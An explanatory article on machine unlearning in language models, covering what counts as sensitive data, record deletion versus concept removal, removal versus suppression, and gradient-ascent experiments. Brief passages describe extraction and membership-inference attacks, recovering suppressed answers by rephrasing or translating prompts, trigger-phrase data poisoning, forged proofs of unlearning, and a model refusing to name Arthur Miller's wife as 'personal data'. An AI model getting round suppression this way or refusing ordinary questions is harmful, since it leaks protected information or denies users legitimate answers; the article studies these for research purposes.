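# What counts as a sensitive input in language-model unlearning: harmful generation, personal data and outdated facts

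## What is unlearning, and what does "sensitive" mean in it?

Machine unlearning refers to methods that change a trained model so that it no longer holds, or no longer uses, something it learned. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, may want a model to stop helping people make weapons, to lose a private person's home address, to stop reciting a copyrighted novel, or to drop a fact that is no longer true. Researchers tend to use the word "sensitive" for all of these. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a review of more than 180 papers, starts from the risk of "memorized sensitive information" and groups privacy, copyright and safety under it. The word also applies to two kinds of input, the texts that developers train a model on and the questions that users later ask it.

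### Where a model keeps what it has learned

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next one. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning*, write the probability of a whole text as the product of these steps:

$$P_\theta(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

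Here $x$ is a text of $T$ tokens and $\theta$ is the model's parameters, the numbers that determine all the probabilities. During training, a program goes through an enormous collection of texts, compares the model's predictions with the actual next tokens, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make those tokens more probable. Each text changes many parameters, which many other texts also change. After enough sentences about France, "Paris" becomes the most probable continuation of "The capital of France is". In that sense the model holds the fact, although nobody wrote an entry for it.

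This makes deletion hard. A clerk can delete one patient's row from a hospital database without changing the others, but a model doesn't store information in rows. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) stress in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that nobody can cleanly locate and delete a single piece of information in a model's parameters. A developer can instead delete the text from the training collection, which does behave like a database, and train a new model on the rest.

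Even that assumes that somebody can find the text. Ken Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, takes the statement "Biden is the US president", which turns up in news articles, books, text messages and his own blog post, and asks whether anyone could ever unlearn all the occurrences. He also asks whether unlearning Joe Biden entails unlearning the colour of Biden's cat. (The statement was true when he wrote it, in May 2024. It has since become an outdated fact, which makes it a better example than he intended.)

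### Forget sets, reference models and two ways of looking for traces

Most unlearning methods start from two sets of examples, a forget set that shows what to remove and a retain set that shows what to keep. For example, one task in *LUME*, a benchmark by Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues, has a forget set of 203 invented biographies and a retain set of another 202.

Unlearning is usually judged against the retraining reference, the model that would have resulted from training without the forget set. If a user asked that model for the phone number of somebody in the 203 biographies, it could only guess or decline, because it never saw the number. A successfully unlearned model should behave the same way. Many papers call retraining the "gold standard", but for large language models the retrained model is mostly hypothetical, since retraining costs too much and outside auditors rarely have the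 training data, as Qiu and colleagues point out.

Memorisation means that a model can reproduce a passage of its training text, rather than having learned a general pattern. Researchers usually test for it by extraction, which means looking for a prompt that makes the model output the passage. *Leverage Unlearning to Sanitize LLMs* (Boutet and Magnana, 2025) cites the best-known case, in which researchers extracted real people's names and addresses from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

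Membership inference is a more indirect test. It uses a model's behaviour to infer whether a given text was in the training data. The simplest version checks whether the model gives the text a suspiciously high probability. Ramakrishna and colleagues ran the test on a model that had completely memorised a set of biographies, and at first it succeeded 100% of the time. With three of the four unlearning methods they tried, the success rate fell to 50%, which is chance level and the result they wanted. With one of these three it then kept falling, which they interpreted as too much unlearning, because a text with an unusually low probability also stands out. At some point in the process, all three methods also wiped out the model's ability to reproduce the retain set, so a model can pass a membership test even though unlearning has badly damaged it.

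### From search results to dangerous abilities

The history of unlearning starts with search engines. In 2014 the European Union's top court affirmed a "right to be forgotten", which lets people have some results for their own name taken down. Google had removed 171,183 links by October of that year and had received more than a quarter of a million requests by July 2015, according to Lehigh University's *New cybersecurity thinking, and a few well-placed calculations*. A link is easy to remove from an index, but it is harder to remove what a system has computed from a person's data. In 2015 Cao and Yang, two computer scientists at Columbia University, addressed this problem in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, which gave the field its name and called the computed information the data's "lineage".

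The obvious way to remove the lineage was, and still is, to retrain without the data. For one malware detector, that took over a day. Cao and Yang rewrote the learning algorithm so that the model depended only on a small number of sums over the training data. To forget an example, the system subtracts its contribution from each sum and updates the model, which took less than a second. This approach suits the fairly simple statistical methods they worked with, but the training of a large language model does not reduce to a few such sums.

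They already used "sensitive" loosely. They wrote that users want systems to forget "certain sensitive data and its complete lineage" for reasons of privacy, security and usability. Their privacy example was a drug-dosing model that leaked patients' genetic markers, and their security example was false data that attackers had planted in a detector's training set. Their usability example was a search that was sensitive only in the sense that somebody wanted it gone. A colleague had lent his laptop to a friend, who searched for the quiz show "Jeopardy!", and the colleague's phone kept showing him news about the show even after he deleted the search.

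Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which began to apply in 2018, gives people a right, with exceptions, to demand that companies erase their personal data. Machine-learning researchers commonly assume that this right covers trained models as well as stored records, although Bogen and colleagues note that this is still an open question. If it does, a company would have to discard a model built from many thousands of people's data or retrain it for every request. Researchers proposed unlearning as a less expensive alternative.

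Generative models expanded the reasons for unlearning. A table in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) traces the change from toxic text and private information in 2022 to the Harry Potter books in 2023 and hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity by 2024. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (2023) made harmful prompts a target. *Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) proposed a single framework for neutralising harmful outputs, preventing made-up misinformation and updating old knowledge. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research up to August 2026, still groups together "personal, copyrighted, or outdated information" as what models may memorise and reproduce.

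Ken Liu tried to sort the reasons for unlearning into two groups. "Access revocation" covers private and copyrighted data, which he treats as borrowed. The owner wants it back and may be entitled to proof that it was removed. "Model correction" covers toxic content, dangerous knowledge and outdated knowledge, where the developer wants a better model and can accept one that is good enough. This grouping is useful because it considers who has a claim against the developer, which a list of topics leaves out. But "model correction" still combines dangerous knowledge, such as a recipe for napalm, with outdated facts, such as the name of a former president.

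### Removal and suppression

As the reasons for unlearning multiplied, the term came to cover two operations, which Bogen and colleagues call removal and suppression. Removal takes the effect of particular data out of the model's parameters. Suppression makes certain outputs less likely, for example with a filter that checks each answer before the user sees it.

Removing training data and suppressing outputs are separate operations, and neither guarantees the other. A developer could remove every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from an image generator's training data, retrain from scratch, and still get pictures that look like Spiderman, because generative models can assemble things that no single training example contains. Bogen and colleagues call this latent information, and their more worrying example is how to synthesise a toxic molecule. Deleting listed documents cannot reliably remove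 knowledge that the model can assemble from other documents. Conversely, a filter that blocks somebody's address leaves the address in the parameters, where an attacker may be able to extract it. A person who asks for erasure under Article 17 may not be asking about the model's outputs.

Outdated facts fit awkwardly with harmful generation and personal data, because a user who asks who the president is wants the current name. Knowledge editing is the term for replacing a model's old answer with a new one. Qiu and colleagues observe that someone editing a model knows in advance what it should say, whereas unlearning need not supply a replacement.

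### One word, several meanings

Boutet and Magnana give the most literal definition of "sensitive". Their system, SANI, takes a list of words and word sequences from the training data and treats everything on it as sensitive. The contents of the list depend on the purpose. A hospital that wants to share a model would list everything that identifies a patient, directly or indirectly. A company would list confidential or copyrighted terms. Someone trying to remove bias from a model would list outliers and poisoned data. SANI then resets a random half of the neurons in the model's last layer and retrains the model on the original texts, without training it to predict the listed terms.

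In one of their experiments, the label "sensitive" had little to do with the words themselves. To imitate a company with secrets, they took a public collection of self-published books, ran an off-the-shelf program that recognises names, and treated the people, places, organisations and miscellaneous names it found as confidential. That gave 380 different words with almost two million occurrences. Before unlearning, the model produced these words 470,000 times in the test. After one round of SANI the count was 60,000, and after two it was 30,000. They counted a word wherever it appeared, in its original place or not. The figures are therefore decent evidence that SANI makes a model avoid words on a list, at least in BERT, which has 110 million parameters and is tiny by current standards. They don't show whether the words belonged on the list, and these words plainly weren't secret. The very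 rarest terms came up slightly more often after unlearning, which would be a problem for a hospital, since a rare surname identifies a patient better than a common one.

In the benchmark by Ramakrishna and colleagues, data counts as sensitive because of its type. Each invented person in its biographies has a name, a birthday, a phone number, an email address, a home address and a US Social Security number from a range that the authorities never issue. These details count as sensitive even though releasing them could not harm any living person. The benchmark also includes Wikipedia biographies of real people, which it labels "public".

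Liao and colleagues use "sensitive" in another sense. They have another language model write a reasoned refusal for every item in their forget set, and in the prompt they describe the user's question as containing "biological information which are sensitive and harmful for human beings". Their examples come from WMDP, a benchmark that tests models on hazardous knowledge. One question they count as within the scope of unlearning asks what distinguishes type VI secretion systems, which are molecular syringes that some bacteria use, from similar injection systems. That question could appear in a microbiology exam. They describe every item in the same way, so a question counts as sensitive because it is in the dataset.

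"Sensitive" is also applied to both training data and users' questions. SANI's word list and the invented biographies are training data, whereas the prompt of Liao and colleagues is about what a user asks. Liu and colleagues use the word for data when they write of "sensitive or illegal information", and for questions when they call harmless prompts "non-sensitive and benign". *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) uses both senses within a few paragraphs, describing training corpora that contain "sensitive content" and classifiers that developers train to "detect sensitive inputs" from users.

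An input can easily be sensitive in one sense but not the other. The wording of "What is the birth date of John Smith?" is harmless, and whether the question is sensitive depends on who John Smith is and where the answer came from. A request for a way to make a toxin can be sensitive even if no training text contains that method.

### What a definition has to settle

Anyone who wants a model to unlearn a sensitive input has to settle who decides what counts as sensitive, what must be removed, what the model should output afterwards, and what would prove that the unlearning worked.

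Xu and colleagues distinguish between the parties that request, authorise and carry out a removal. The person concerned can request the removal of personal data. Hazardous knowledge has no such owner, so a developer or a regulator has to decide what to remove, and there may be nobody to complain about an outdated fact. SANI's book experiment used a name-recognition program to generate the list of sensitive items.

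Unlearning may aim to remove a specific set of documents or everything that conveys the same knowledge. Liao and colleagues take the broader aim for harmful information, which includes rewordings, and they also test for translations. For a person's record, removing specific documents may be enough, but it may not be if other documents repeat the details.

Unlearning research often gives no thought to how the model will answer afterwards. In *Large Language Model Unlearning*, a model asked for the answer key to a heavy-machinery licensing exam returned only blank space after unlearning. Liao and colleagues object to blank output, and to the strings of slashes and asterisks that other methods produce, because a user cannot tell whether the model is refusing or broken. Their own method produces refusals with explanations, but some of the results are odd. One of their models refused to name the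 famous actress whom the playwright Arthur Miller had married, on the grounds that a marriage is personal data, and they present this as a success. For an outdated fact, both a blank and a polite refusal would be failures.

The evidence needed to show unlearning depends on why the input is sensitive. A membership test at chance level is relevant to a person who wants a record removed, but it is weak evidence about whether a model can still help make a toxin. Xu and colleagues point out that a refusal does not show removal. Sometimes the examples researchers give don't match the leaks they report. Liao and colleagues report that a model that had unlearned a question about secretion systems in English still revealed the knowledge in Spanish, but the Spanish test they print produced a muddled story about a woman's tumour surgery that didn't mention secretion systems.

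## Is the target a list of documents or a whole subject?

An unlearning method can receive the same three documents about a toxin for two different purposes. The documents may be the complete list of what the model must forget, perhaps because their author withdrew permission to use them, or they may be a sample from a subject that the model should no longer know anything about.

Record deletion means removing the influence of listed training examples and nothing more. Concept removal means removing a whole subject or behaviour, and the forget set contains only some examples of it. Researchers have defined both by comparison with a model that never saw certain data, and the definitions differ only in which data the model never saw.

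### The definition for a list of documents

The usual definition of record deletion borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical standard under which an observer can barely tell whether a data set included any one person. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give it in a form that Neel and colleagues published in 2021:

$$\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D \setminus S) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(D), S, D) \in R] + \delta$$

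$$\Pr[\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(D), S, D) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{A}(D \setminus S) \in R] + \delta$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the training procedure, $D$ is the full training data and $S$ is the forget set. $\mathcal{A}(D)$ is the original model, and $\mathcal{A}(D \setminus S)$ is the retraining reference, trained on everything in $D$ except $S$. The unlearning method, $\mathcal{U}$, takes the original model, the forget set and the training data, and returns a changed model. Both inequalities must hold for every collection $R$ of possible models.

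The definition uses probabilities because training is partly random. The parameters start from random values and the texts arrive in random order, so two retraining runs produce slightly different models. The probabilities measure how often each procedure produces a model in $R$. For example, $R$ might contain all the models that complete "Her number is" with one particular telephone number. If one retrained model in a thousand does that by chance, roughly one unlearned model in a thousand may do it too.

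The number $\varepsilon$ limits the ratio between the two frequencies. At $\varepsilon = 0$ the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is 1, and at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ it is about 1.22, so an outcome can be at most about 22% more common in one group of models than in the other. The number $\delta$ is a small allowance for rare outcomes that exceed this limit. *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods* (Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues, 2024) leaves out $\delta$.

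Under this definition, an unlearned model can still answer questions about the forget set correctly. If the retrained model can answer a question about a deleted document because other documents taught it the answer, the unlearned model should answer it too. Unlearning only has to remove what the model learned from $S$ and could not have learned from the remaining documents.

### What one document contributes

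How much extra knowledge there is depends on the document. Triantafillou and colleagues measure it with a memorisation score that Feldman proposed in 2020. For a training example $i$, with input $x_i$ and target answer $y_i$, the score is

$$\text{mem}(\mathcal{A}, D, i) = \Pr_{f \sim \mathcal{A}(D)}[f(x_i) = y_i] - \Pr_{f \sim \mathcal{A}(D \setminus \{x_i\})}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

The first term is the chance that a model trained on all the data gives the target answer, and the second is the same chance for a model trained without the example. If somebody labelled a photograph of a cat "chair", a model trained on that photograph may call it a chair, but no other model would, so the score is close to 1. A correctly labelled photograph of an ordinary cat scores close to 0, because a model can learn the right label from the other cat photographs.

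A language model assigns a probability to a whole text, so Baluta and colleagues take the difference between the text's log-probability when it is in the training data and when it is not.

A document can also affect what the model does with other documents. The cross-influence of example $i$ on example $j$ is the same subtraction with a different question in it:

$$\text{xinf}(\mathcal{A}, D, i, j) = \Pr_{f \sim \mathcal{A}(D)}[f(x_j) = y_j] - \Pr_{f \sim \mathcal{A}(D \setminus \{x_i\})}[f(x_j) = y_j]$$

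Triantafillou and colleagues use these two quantities to work out what a perfect record deletion would do. If the forget set has little influence on itself or on anything else, the model doesn't change, as would happen with a paragraph that repeats what hundreds of chemistry articles say. If the forget set has a strong influence on itself and little on anything else, the model loses the forget set and keeps the rest, as with a telephone number that appears on one web page. If both influences are strong, the model loses the forget set and also gets worse at other things. Removing the only worked examples of a mathematical technique could have that effect.

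The formulas remove one example at a time, which can mislead. If two pages print the same telephone number, each page may score close to 0 because the model can learn the number from the other page, even though deleting both would erase it. A developer therefore has to measure the influence of the forget set as a whole.

Baluta and colleagues tested how well a common method handles these differences. They trained a small translation model, with 220 million parameters, on German and English sentence pairs. They mixed random ten-character strings and extra ordinary sentence pairs into its training data, repeating each one once, ten times or a hundred times. A second model, trained without the additions, served as the reference. They then applied gradient ascent to the first model, which reverses training by adjusting the parameters to make the chosen text less probable.

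Unlearning 512 random strings hardly affected translation quality, although after one pass the strings were still more familiar to the model than random strings it had never seen. Unlearning 512 ordinary sentence pairs quickly made translations worse, even though the reference model, which had never seen those pairs, translated about as well as the original. Similar sentences elsewhere in the training data also became less familiar to the model, while similar sentences from outside the training data hardly changed. Gradient ascent therefore affected sentences that nobody had listed, which record deletion should not do, but it didn't remove a general pattern either. The model was tiny by current standards, and the method had no retain set to limit its effects, so the result is better evidence about plain gradient ascent than about unlearning in general.

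### The definition for a whole subject

For concept removal, Triantafillou and colleagues change the reference model. Let $S_{\text{full}}$ be the complete set of training examples that show a behaviour, or convey a concept, and let $S$ be the part of it that the developer has collected. Then the unlearned model should be indistinguishable from one that trained without any of $S_{\text{full}}$:

$$\mathcal{U}(\mathcal{A}(D), S, D) \approx \mathcal{A}(D \setminus S_{\text{full}}), \qquad S \subseteq S_{\text{full}} \subset D$$

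They deliberately leave open how to measure "indistinguishable"; the inequalities above would be one way to do so. The unlearning method still receives only $S$, so it has to generalise from these examples to ones it wasn't given, much as a model in training generalises from its texts to new sentences. When $S$ contains all of $S_{\text{full}}$, concept removal and record deletion are the same task.

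An example with invented numbers shows how far apart they can be. One question is about a toxin and has four answer options, so a guess is correct with probability 0.25. The other asks for a private person's telephone number.

| Probability of a correct answer | Original model | Retrained without the listed documents ($S$) | Retrained without every document on the subject ($S_{\text{full}}$) |
|---|---|---|---|
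| Question about the toxin (three documents listed) | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Private telephone number | 0.70 | near 0 | near 0 |

For the toxin question, the three listed documents account for only 0.02 of the model's success rate, while the whole subject accounts for 0.65. The model retrained without the three documents fails on the question with probability 0.12. If the developer wants $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0$, the unlearned model has to fail with a probability between $0.12/1.22$ and $0.12 \times 1.22$, or between 0.098 and 0.147. Its success rate therefore has to be between about 0.85 and 0.90. The original model is already in that range, so on this question the developer could satisfy record deletion by doing nothing.

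Concept removal would require a success rate between about 0.20 and 0.31. A method that lowered the model's rate to 0.25 would meet that requirement but fail record deletion, because it removed information the model had also learned from documents nobody asked to remove. A method that lowered the rate to 0.05 would fail both, because a model can avoid the right option that reliably only if it still contains the information needed to identify it.

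For the telephone number, both definitions require a success rate near 0 because the list includes every document that contains it, so it doesn't matter which definition the developer had in mind. If an unlisted club newsletter also printed the number, a model retrained without the listed documents might still produce it with probability 0.60, and the two definitions would then require different success rates for the number as well.

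One question can prove that a method fails a definition but not that it meets it, because the inequalities have to hold for every collection $R$. Baluta and colleagues use the same logic to derive a lower bound on $\varepsilon$ from a single test.

The gap also shows up in experiments. Triantafillou and colleagues cite 2024 work by Goel and colleagues on corrupted training data, in which record-deletion methods failed badly when the forget set contained only some of the corrupted examples. They also point to models trained with differential privacy, which depend very little on any single example. Deleting one record from such a model requires no change, but removing a concept could require a large one.

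A method occasionally generalises beyond its forget set by accident. Triantafillou and colleagues mention a 2024 study in which a model that unlearns the steps for theft may also lose the steps for making a bomb. They interpret this as unlearning the ability to respond harmfully, but it could equally mean that the model learned to refuse a broader range of requests.

The weak point of the definition is $S_{\text{full}}$. Triantafillou and colleagues admit that in practice nobody may be able to list every example of a behaviour, and that a partial forget set doesn't determine what the behaviour is. For example, a forget set of three documents about a plant toxin could represent that toxin, plant toxins in general or all of toxicology. Triantafillou and colleagues exclude very general abilities, such as detecting edges in images, because so many different examples contribute to them that no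 particular subset is the natural one to remove. They also note that researchers usually work on large pretrained models whose training data they don't control, so the forget set may not even be part of $D$. In that case the definition doesn't strictly apply, and they suggest broadening it.

They classify most requests about personal data as record deletion, along with requests about outdated data points and specific copyrighted sentences. They classify dangerous knowledge as concept removal.

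### Two papers, one word, opposite meanings

Triantafillou and colleagues call record deletion "untraining" and keep the word "unlearning" for concept removal. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue nearly the reverse in *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, saying that "machine unlearning" should mean only the removal of a precisely specified forget set, with retraining as the standard. They accept many ways of measuring closeness to the retrained model, in its parameters or in its behaviour. A researcher who says a model has "unlearned" a toxin is using the word correctly by the first definition but not by the second.

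Yoon and colleagues object to the wider use because the goals are matters of policy. If a model should forget how to help with bomb-making, somebody has to decide whether to block only step-by-step instructions or a good deal of chemistry as well. If it should forget that Paris is the capital of France, they have to decide whether it may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. "Forget Stephen King" might cover his biography, his novels, quotations from them or discussions of the film adaptations. In their view, the main problem is that such requests are about what the model should do, which can't be determined from the training data, rather than that the forget set is hard to write down. They would call methods for these goals suppression, editing, refusal or alignment, depending on the method.

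Deleting a list of records can still mean removing a broad ability. Yoon and colleagues use the term "derived capability" for a skill that a model gained from the forget set and can apply to new cases. Their main example is a company that trains a model, without permission, on mathematical reasoning written by a competitor's model and later has to unlearn it. Making the model refuse every problem in that data wouldn't be enough if it still solved new problems better than it would have without the data. A model retrained without the data would lack this extra ability, so a properly unlearned model must lose it too, even if users liked it. The same applies to data poisoning, in which an attacker plants training examples to create a behaviour, such as a wrong answer whenever a trigger phrase appears. Deleting the examples should also remove the behaviour, but Yoon and colleagues cite experiments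 in which existing methods often failed to do this.

The papers agree on more than their vocabulary suggests. If a committee did write out $S_{\text{full}}$ for the toxin, retraining without it would delete a precisely specified set, which Yoon and colleagues accept as machine unlearning. Mathematically, concept removal is record deletion with a longer list, except that the method is given only part of the list. The papers disagree mainly about the list's boundary, which Triantafillou and colleagues treat as given, while Yoon and colleagues think that drawing it is most of the problem. For hazardous knowledge, Yoon and colleagues seem right about who has to decide, since no training set marks the line between chemistry and weapons. But once the line is drawn, a model trained without the subject is a sensible target, and Yoon and colleagues' proposal to use different words doesn't provide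 a better one.

### Can anyone produce the reference model?

Yoon and colleagues consider several objections to their position, including that retraining a frontier model is rarely possible in practice. They reply that a goal can be difficult without being the wrong goal. A researcher can use a substitute, such as a smaller retrained model or a copy of the model saved just before training on the forget set, and state what it approximates. In their conference slides, *The Term “Machine Unlearning” Is Overused in LLMs* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026), they also concede that nobody can check indistinguishability directly.

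The substitutes work better for some data than for others. A company that added customer records in a final round of training probably has a copy of the model from before that round. But if somebody's address was on one of billions of web pages in the training data, a copy from before the model was trained on that page would lack a great deal besides the address.

Another difficulty would remain even with a larger computing budget. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) studies methods that receive only the trained model and the forget set, not the rest of the training data. Many gradient-ascent methods for language models work this way or nearly so. The paper proves that for some learning procedures, no such method can reliably match retraining.

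Radić and colleagues' simplest case is a learner that stores only the smallest number in its training set. In an invented example, one training set is 3, 5 and 9, and another is 3, 8 and 9. The learner stores 3 in both cases. If somebody then asks it to forget the 3, retraining would give 5 for the first set and 8 for the second. In both cases the unlearning method has only the stored 3 and the request to forget it, so it can't get both right. They find similar cases for medians and for a standard type of linear classifier.

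To handle later deletions using only the model, a simple learner would have to store more about its data than its ordinary work requires. The information it must keep grows at least in proportion to the number of deletions it has to support. This is awkward for privacy, because preparing to delete people's data would mean storing more of it in the meantime. The proofs cover simple learners rather than language models, and a developer who keeps the remaining training data can avoid the problem.

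Radić and colleagues also have to adjust the definition to cover training procedures with no randomness. They compare the unlearned model with a retrained model that has gone through the same unlearning method with an empty request. A method that returned the same useless model every time would pass this comparison, so they also require that an empty request leave a model close to what it was.

### Is it enough that the model doesn't answer?

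Yoon and colleagues accept that stopping the model from giving out the number or the recipe is often enough when the only risk is exposure. They say this is not unlearning, because a rephrased question can bring back the hidden answer, and because a derived capability can survive even if the model refuses every question in the forget set.

Cooper, Bogen and colleagues add a legal reason in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. If a law required a developer to remove a particular document from a model's training data, making the model less likely to repeat the document would probably not satisfy the law. Suppression can also depend on keeping the information. A filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman has to recognise him, so a company using one would need to keep information about him elsewhere in the system even if it removed him completely from its image generator.

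Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of unlearning methods, sort the methods by whether they aim at removal or suppression, and suggest that data protection law may demand removal while blocking harmful knowledge may only need suppression. But their formal definition doesn't separate the two. It asks for outputs as close as possible to those of the retrained model:

$$p_u = \arg\min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} D(p, p^*)$$

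Here $p^*$ is the retrained model's distribution over outputs, $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of distributions that a method can reach, and $D$ is now a distance measure rather than the training data. Ren and colleagues explicitly include methods that leave the parameters alone and only add instructions to the user's prompt. A filter that perfectly imitated the retrained model would therefore count as complete unlearning, even though all the data would still be in the parameters. The definition that compares whole models would rule this out, because its $R$ can depend on the parameters.

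Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, think unlearning should focus on a model's outputs. They ask whether a person should prefer a model that never trained on her data but may still reveal private information about her, or one that did train on her data but is guaranteed not to reveal that information. They choose the model with the guarantee.

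Alkhatib and colleagues argue in part that small changes in parameters can cause large changes in behaviour. Their simplest example is a model that computes $f(x) = a \cdot b \cdot x$. If $a$ is 1,000 and $b$ is 0.01 (figures chosen here for illustration), an input of 1 gives 10, and raising $b$ by 0.01 doubles the output to 20. This is a good argument against judging an unlearned model by the distance between its parameters and those of a retrained one. It is a weaker argument against the definition with $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, which compares how often outcomes occur. If both numbers are small, any behaviour must be about as common among unlearned models as among retrained ones. The argument is stronger when $\varepsilon$ is large, because the guarantee then barely constrains behaviour.

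They also cite a result that a model's owner can forge a proof of unlearning. The owner shows a record of training steps that never include the deleted data, although training on that data could have produced the same steps. This is a serious problem for outsiders who have to check a deletion, but it doesn't change what deletion means.

They instead propose a statistical limit on bad outputs, for example on how often a model leaks private information. The idea is based on conformal prediction, a technique that uses a held-back sample to set a threshold that guarantees a chosen error rate on new inputs. The guarantee holds when the new inputs are of the same kind as the sample. Prompts from ordinary users may meet that condition, but an attacker's deliberately unusual prompts won't. Such a limit could therefore be useful for accidental leaks, but it would give much less protection against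 someone trying to extract a weapon recipe.

### Is the retrained model the right standard?

Even if retraining were free, it might not give the person making the request what they wanted. Cooper and colleagues point out that a retrained model may still produce a deleted telephone number, because it has learned what telephone numbers look like. This would be rare with a long random number. Their health example is more realistic. Suppose a developer retrains a model without one woman's records, but the model still learns from the records of many similar people. A user who supplies the woman's address and a few other details could still get an answer that reveals something about her health.

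Deleting more data doesn't solve this neatly. To stop an image generator from producing Spiderman, a developer could delete the copyrighted pictures but miss the photographs of people in Halloween costumes. Deleting everything about comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue might work, but it would ruin the model for many other purposes. Cooper and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses retraining as a standard has already made a debatable choice about which data to leave out. Their argument applies most directly to $S_{\text{full}}$, because any boundary for it will be too narrow or too wide for somebody.

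Yoon and colleagues accept that a retrained model may still answer, because the same information appears elsewhere in the data, and that it may invent an answer when the evidence is gone. They argue that machine unlearning was never meant to guarantee silence or accuracy. If the remaining documents contain the answer and the developer may use them, the unlearned model should give it. In their view, a developer who still wants the model to stay silent has a policy goal and should say so. This position is consistent, but it counts as complete successes some results that nobody worried about toxins would accept, such as the model in the invented example that answers the toxin question correctly 88% of the time.

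### Would a qualifier be enough?

Since "unlearning" is already widely used, researchers could keep the term for everything and add a qualifier, such as "data unlearning" or "behaviour unlearning". Yoon and colleagues call this a reasonable compromise, provided that researchers state a guarantee and a standard of comparison for each qualifier. They complain that researchers often promise deletion and then report only that the model stopped answering.

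Triantafillou and colleagues are more sceptical of the terms "data unlearning" and "concept unlearning", which some researchers already use. A developer always gives the method some data, even when the aim is to remove a concept, so it is unclear whether the terms refer to the data supplied or to what the model loses. If a developer supplies three documents and the model loses a whole subject, either term would fit. They also doubt that it is enough for each paper to explain its own setting, because readers then can't easily compare results or tell which methods suit which problem.

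A label is useful if readers can tell from it which model to compare with. "Unlearned the three documents, compared with retraining without them" is clumsy, but readers can check it, whereas "unlearned the sensitive information about the toxin" could describe a model that succeeds 88% of the time or one that only guesses.

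## Does harmful generation mean harmful answers or hazardous knowledge?

A developer who wants a model to stop helping people make a toxin could try to change the model's outputs or the knowledge it contains. Harmful generation is output that is abusive or would help someone do harm. Hazardous knowledge is knowledge in the model that would help someone cause serious harm, whether or not the model now answers questions about it. A model can contain a toxin recipe and refuse to give it, and a model with no hazardous knowledge can still write a racist insult. Unlearning researchers have often trained models on harmful answers, counted how many harmful answers remained, and described the reduction as a loss of harmful knowledge.

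### How harm entered the definition

*Large Language Model Unlearning*, a 2023 paper by Yuanshun Yao, Xiaojun Xu and Yang Liu of ByteDance, made harmful prompts a target of unlearning. It listed five things to remove: harmful responses, copyrighted text, false statements, data from users who had withdrawn consent, and output that no longer complied after a policy change. According to the paper, all five raised the same technical question of how to remove the effect of training samples quickly.

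For harmful responses, Yao and colleagues defined the forget set as pairs of an undesirable prompt, such as "What is the most efficient way to kill people?", and an undesirable output. Neither has to come from the model's training data, and the output doesn't have to come from the model. Users can report such pairs, or testers can collect them by provoking a model. Yao and colleagues reasoned that the training data was too large and varied to search, so the pairs could represent a general concept such as harmfulness. For copyrighted books, they noted that the forget set usually is part of the training data. They therefore used "unlearning" both for removing the effect of a known text and for changing a behaviour with no identified source.

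They also stopped using a retrained model as the reference. Instead, they judged unlearning by whether the model's output differed as much as possible from the undesirable one, so a blank or a string of nonsense counts as success. They assumed that a developer with little money has examples of bad answers but none of good ones, and argued that stopping harmful output matters more than producing a polite refusal.

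Each training step changes the parameters $\theta_t$ in three ways at once:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \epsilon_1 \nabla L_{\text{fgt}} - \epsilon_2 \nabla L_{\text{rdn}} - \epsilon_3 \nabla L_{\text{nor}}$$

Each $L$ is a loss, a number that training tries to reduce. The symbol $\nabla$ gives the direction in which changing the parameters would increase that loss fastest, and the weights $\epsilon$ set how much each loss counts. The forgetting loss is

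$$L_{\text{fgt}} = \sum_{(x,y) \in D_{\text{fgt}}} \log P_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $x$ is a harmful prompt and $y$ its harmful answer. Reducing this loss makes the answer less probable, which is gradient ascent again. The random mismatch loss trains the model to respond to the same prompts with unrelated answers $y'$ from a set $Y$:

$$L_{\text{rdn}} = -\sum_{x \in D_{\text{fgt}}} \frac{1}{|Y|} \sum_{y' \in Y} \log P_\theta(y' \mid x)$$

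The answers in $Y$ come from ordinary questions, so a prompt about hurting people might get a sentence about geography. The third loss preserves performance on normal prompts:

$$L_{\text{nor}} = \sum_{(x,y) \in D_{\text{nor}}} \sum_i \text{KL}\big(P_{\theta_o}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i}) \,\|\, P_{\theta_t}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<i})\big)$$

Here $\theta_o$ is the original model, $y_{<i}$ is the part of the answer before token $i$, and KL measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another. The three formulas do not distinguish between knowing a fact and being willing to state it.

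Yao and colleagues took their harmful pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of questions and answers with safety labels, and their normal questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of factual questions. With all three losses, the share of harmful answers from the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 fell from 54% to 1% on prompts in the forget set and from 51.5% to 3% on new harmful prompts. Most of the output was blank or nonsensical. In a separate test with a smaller model, the listed answers had become extremely improbable after about 200 training steps, but other harmful answers evidently remained available, because the model kept producing insults until about 1,000 steps.

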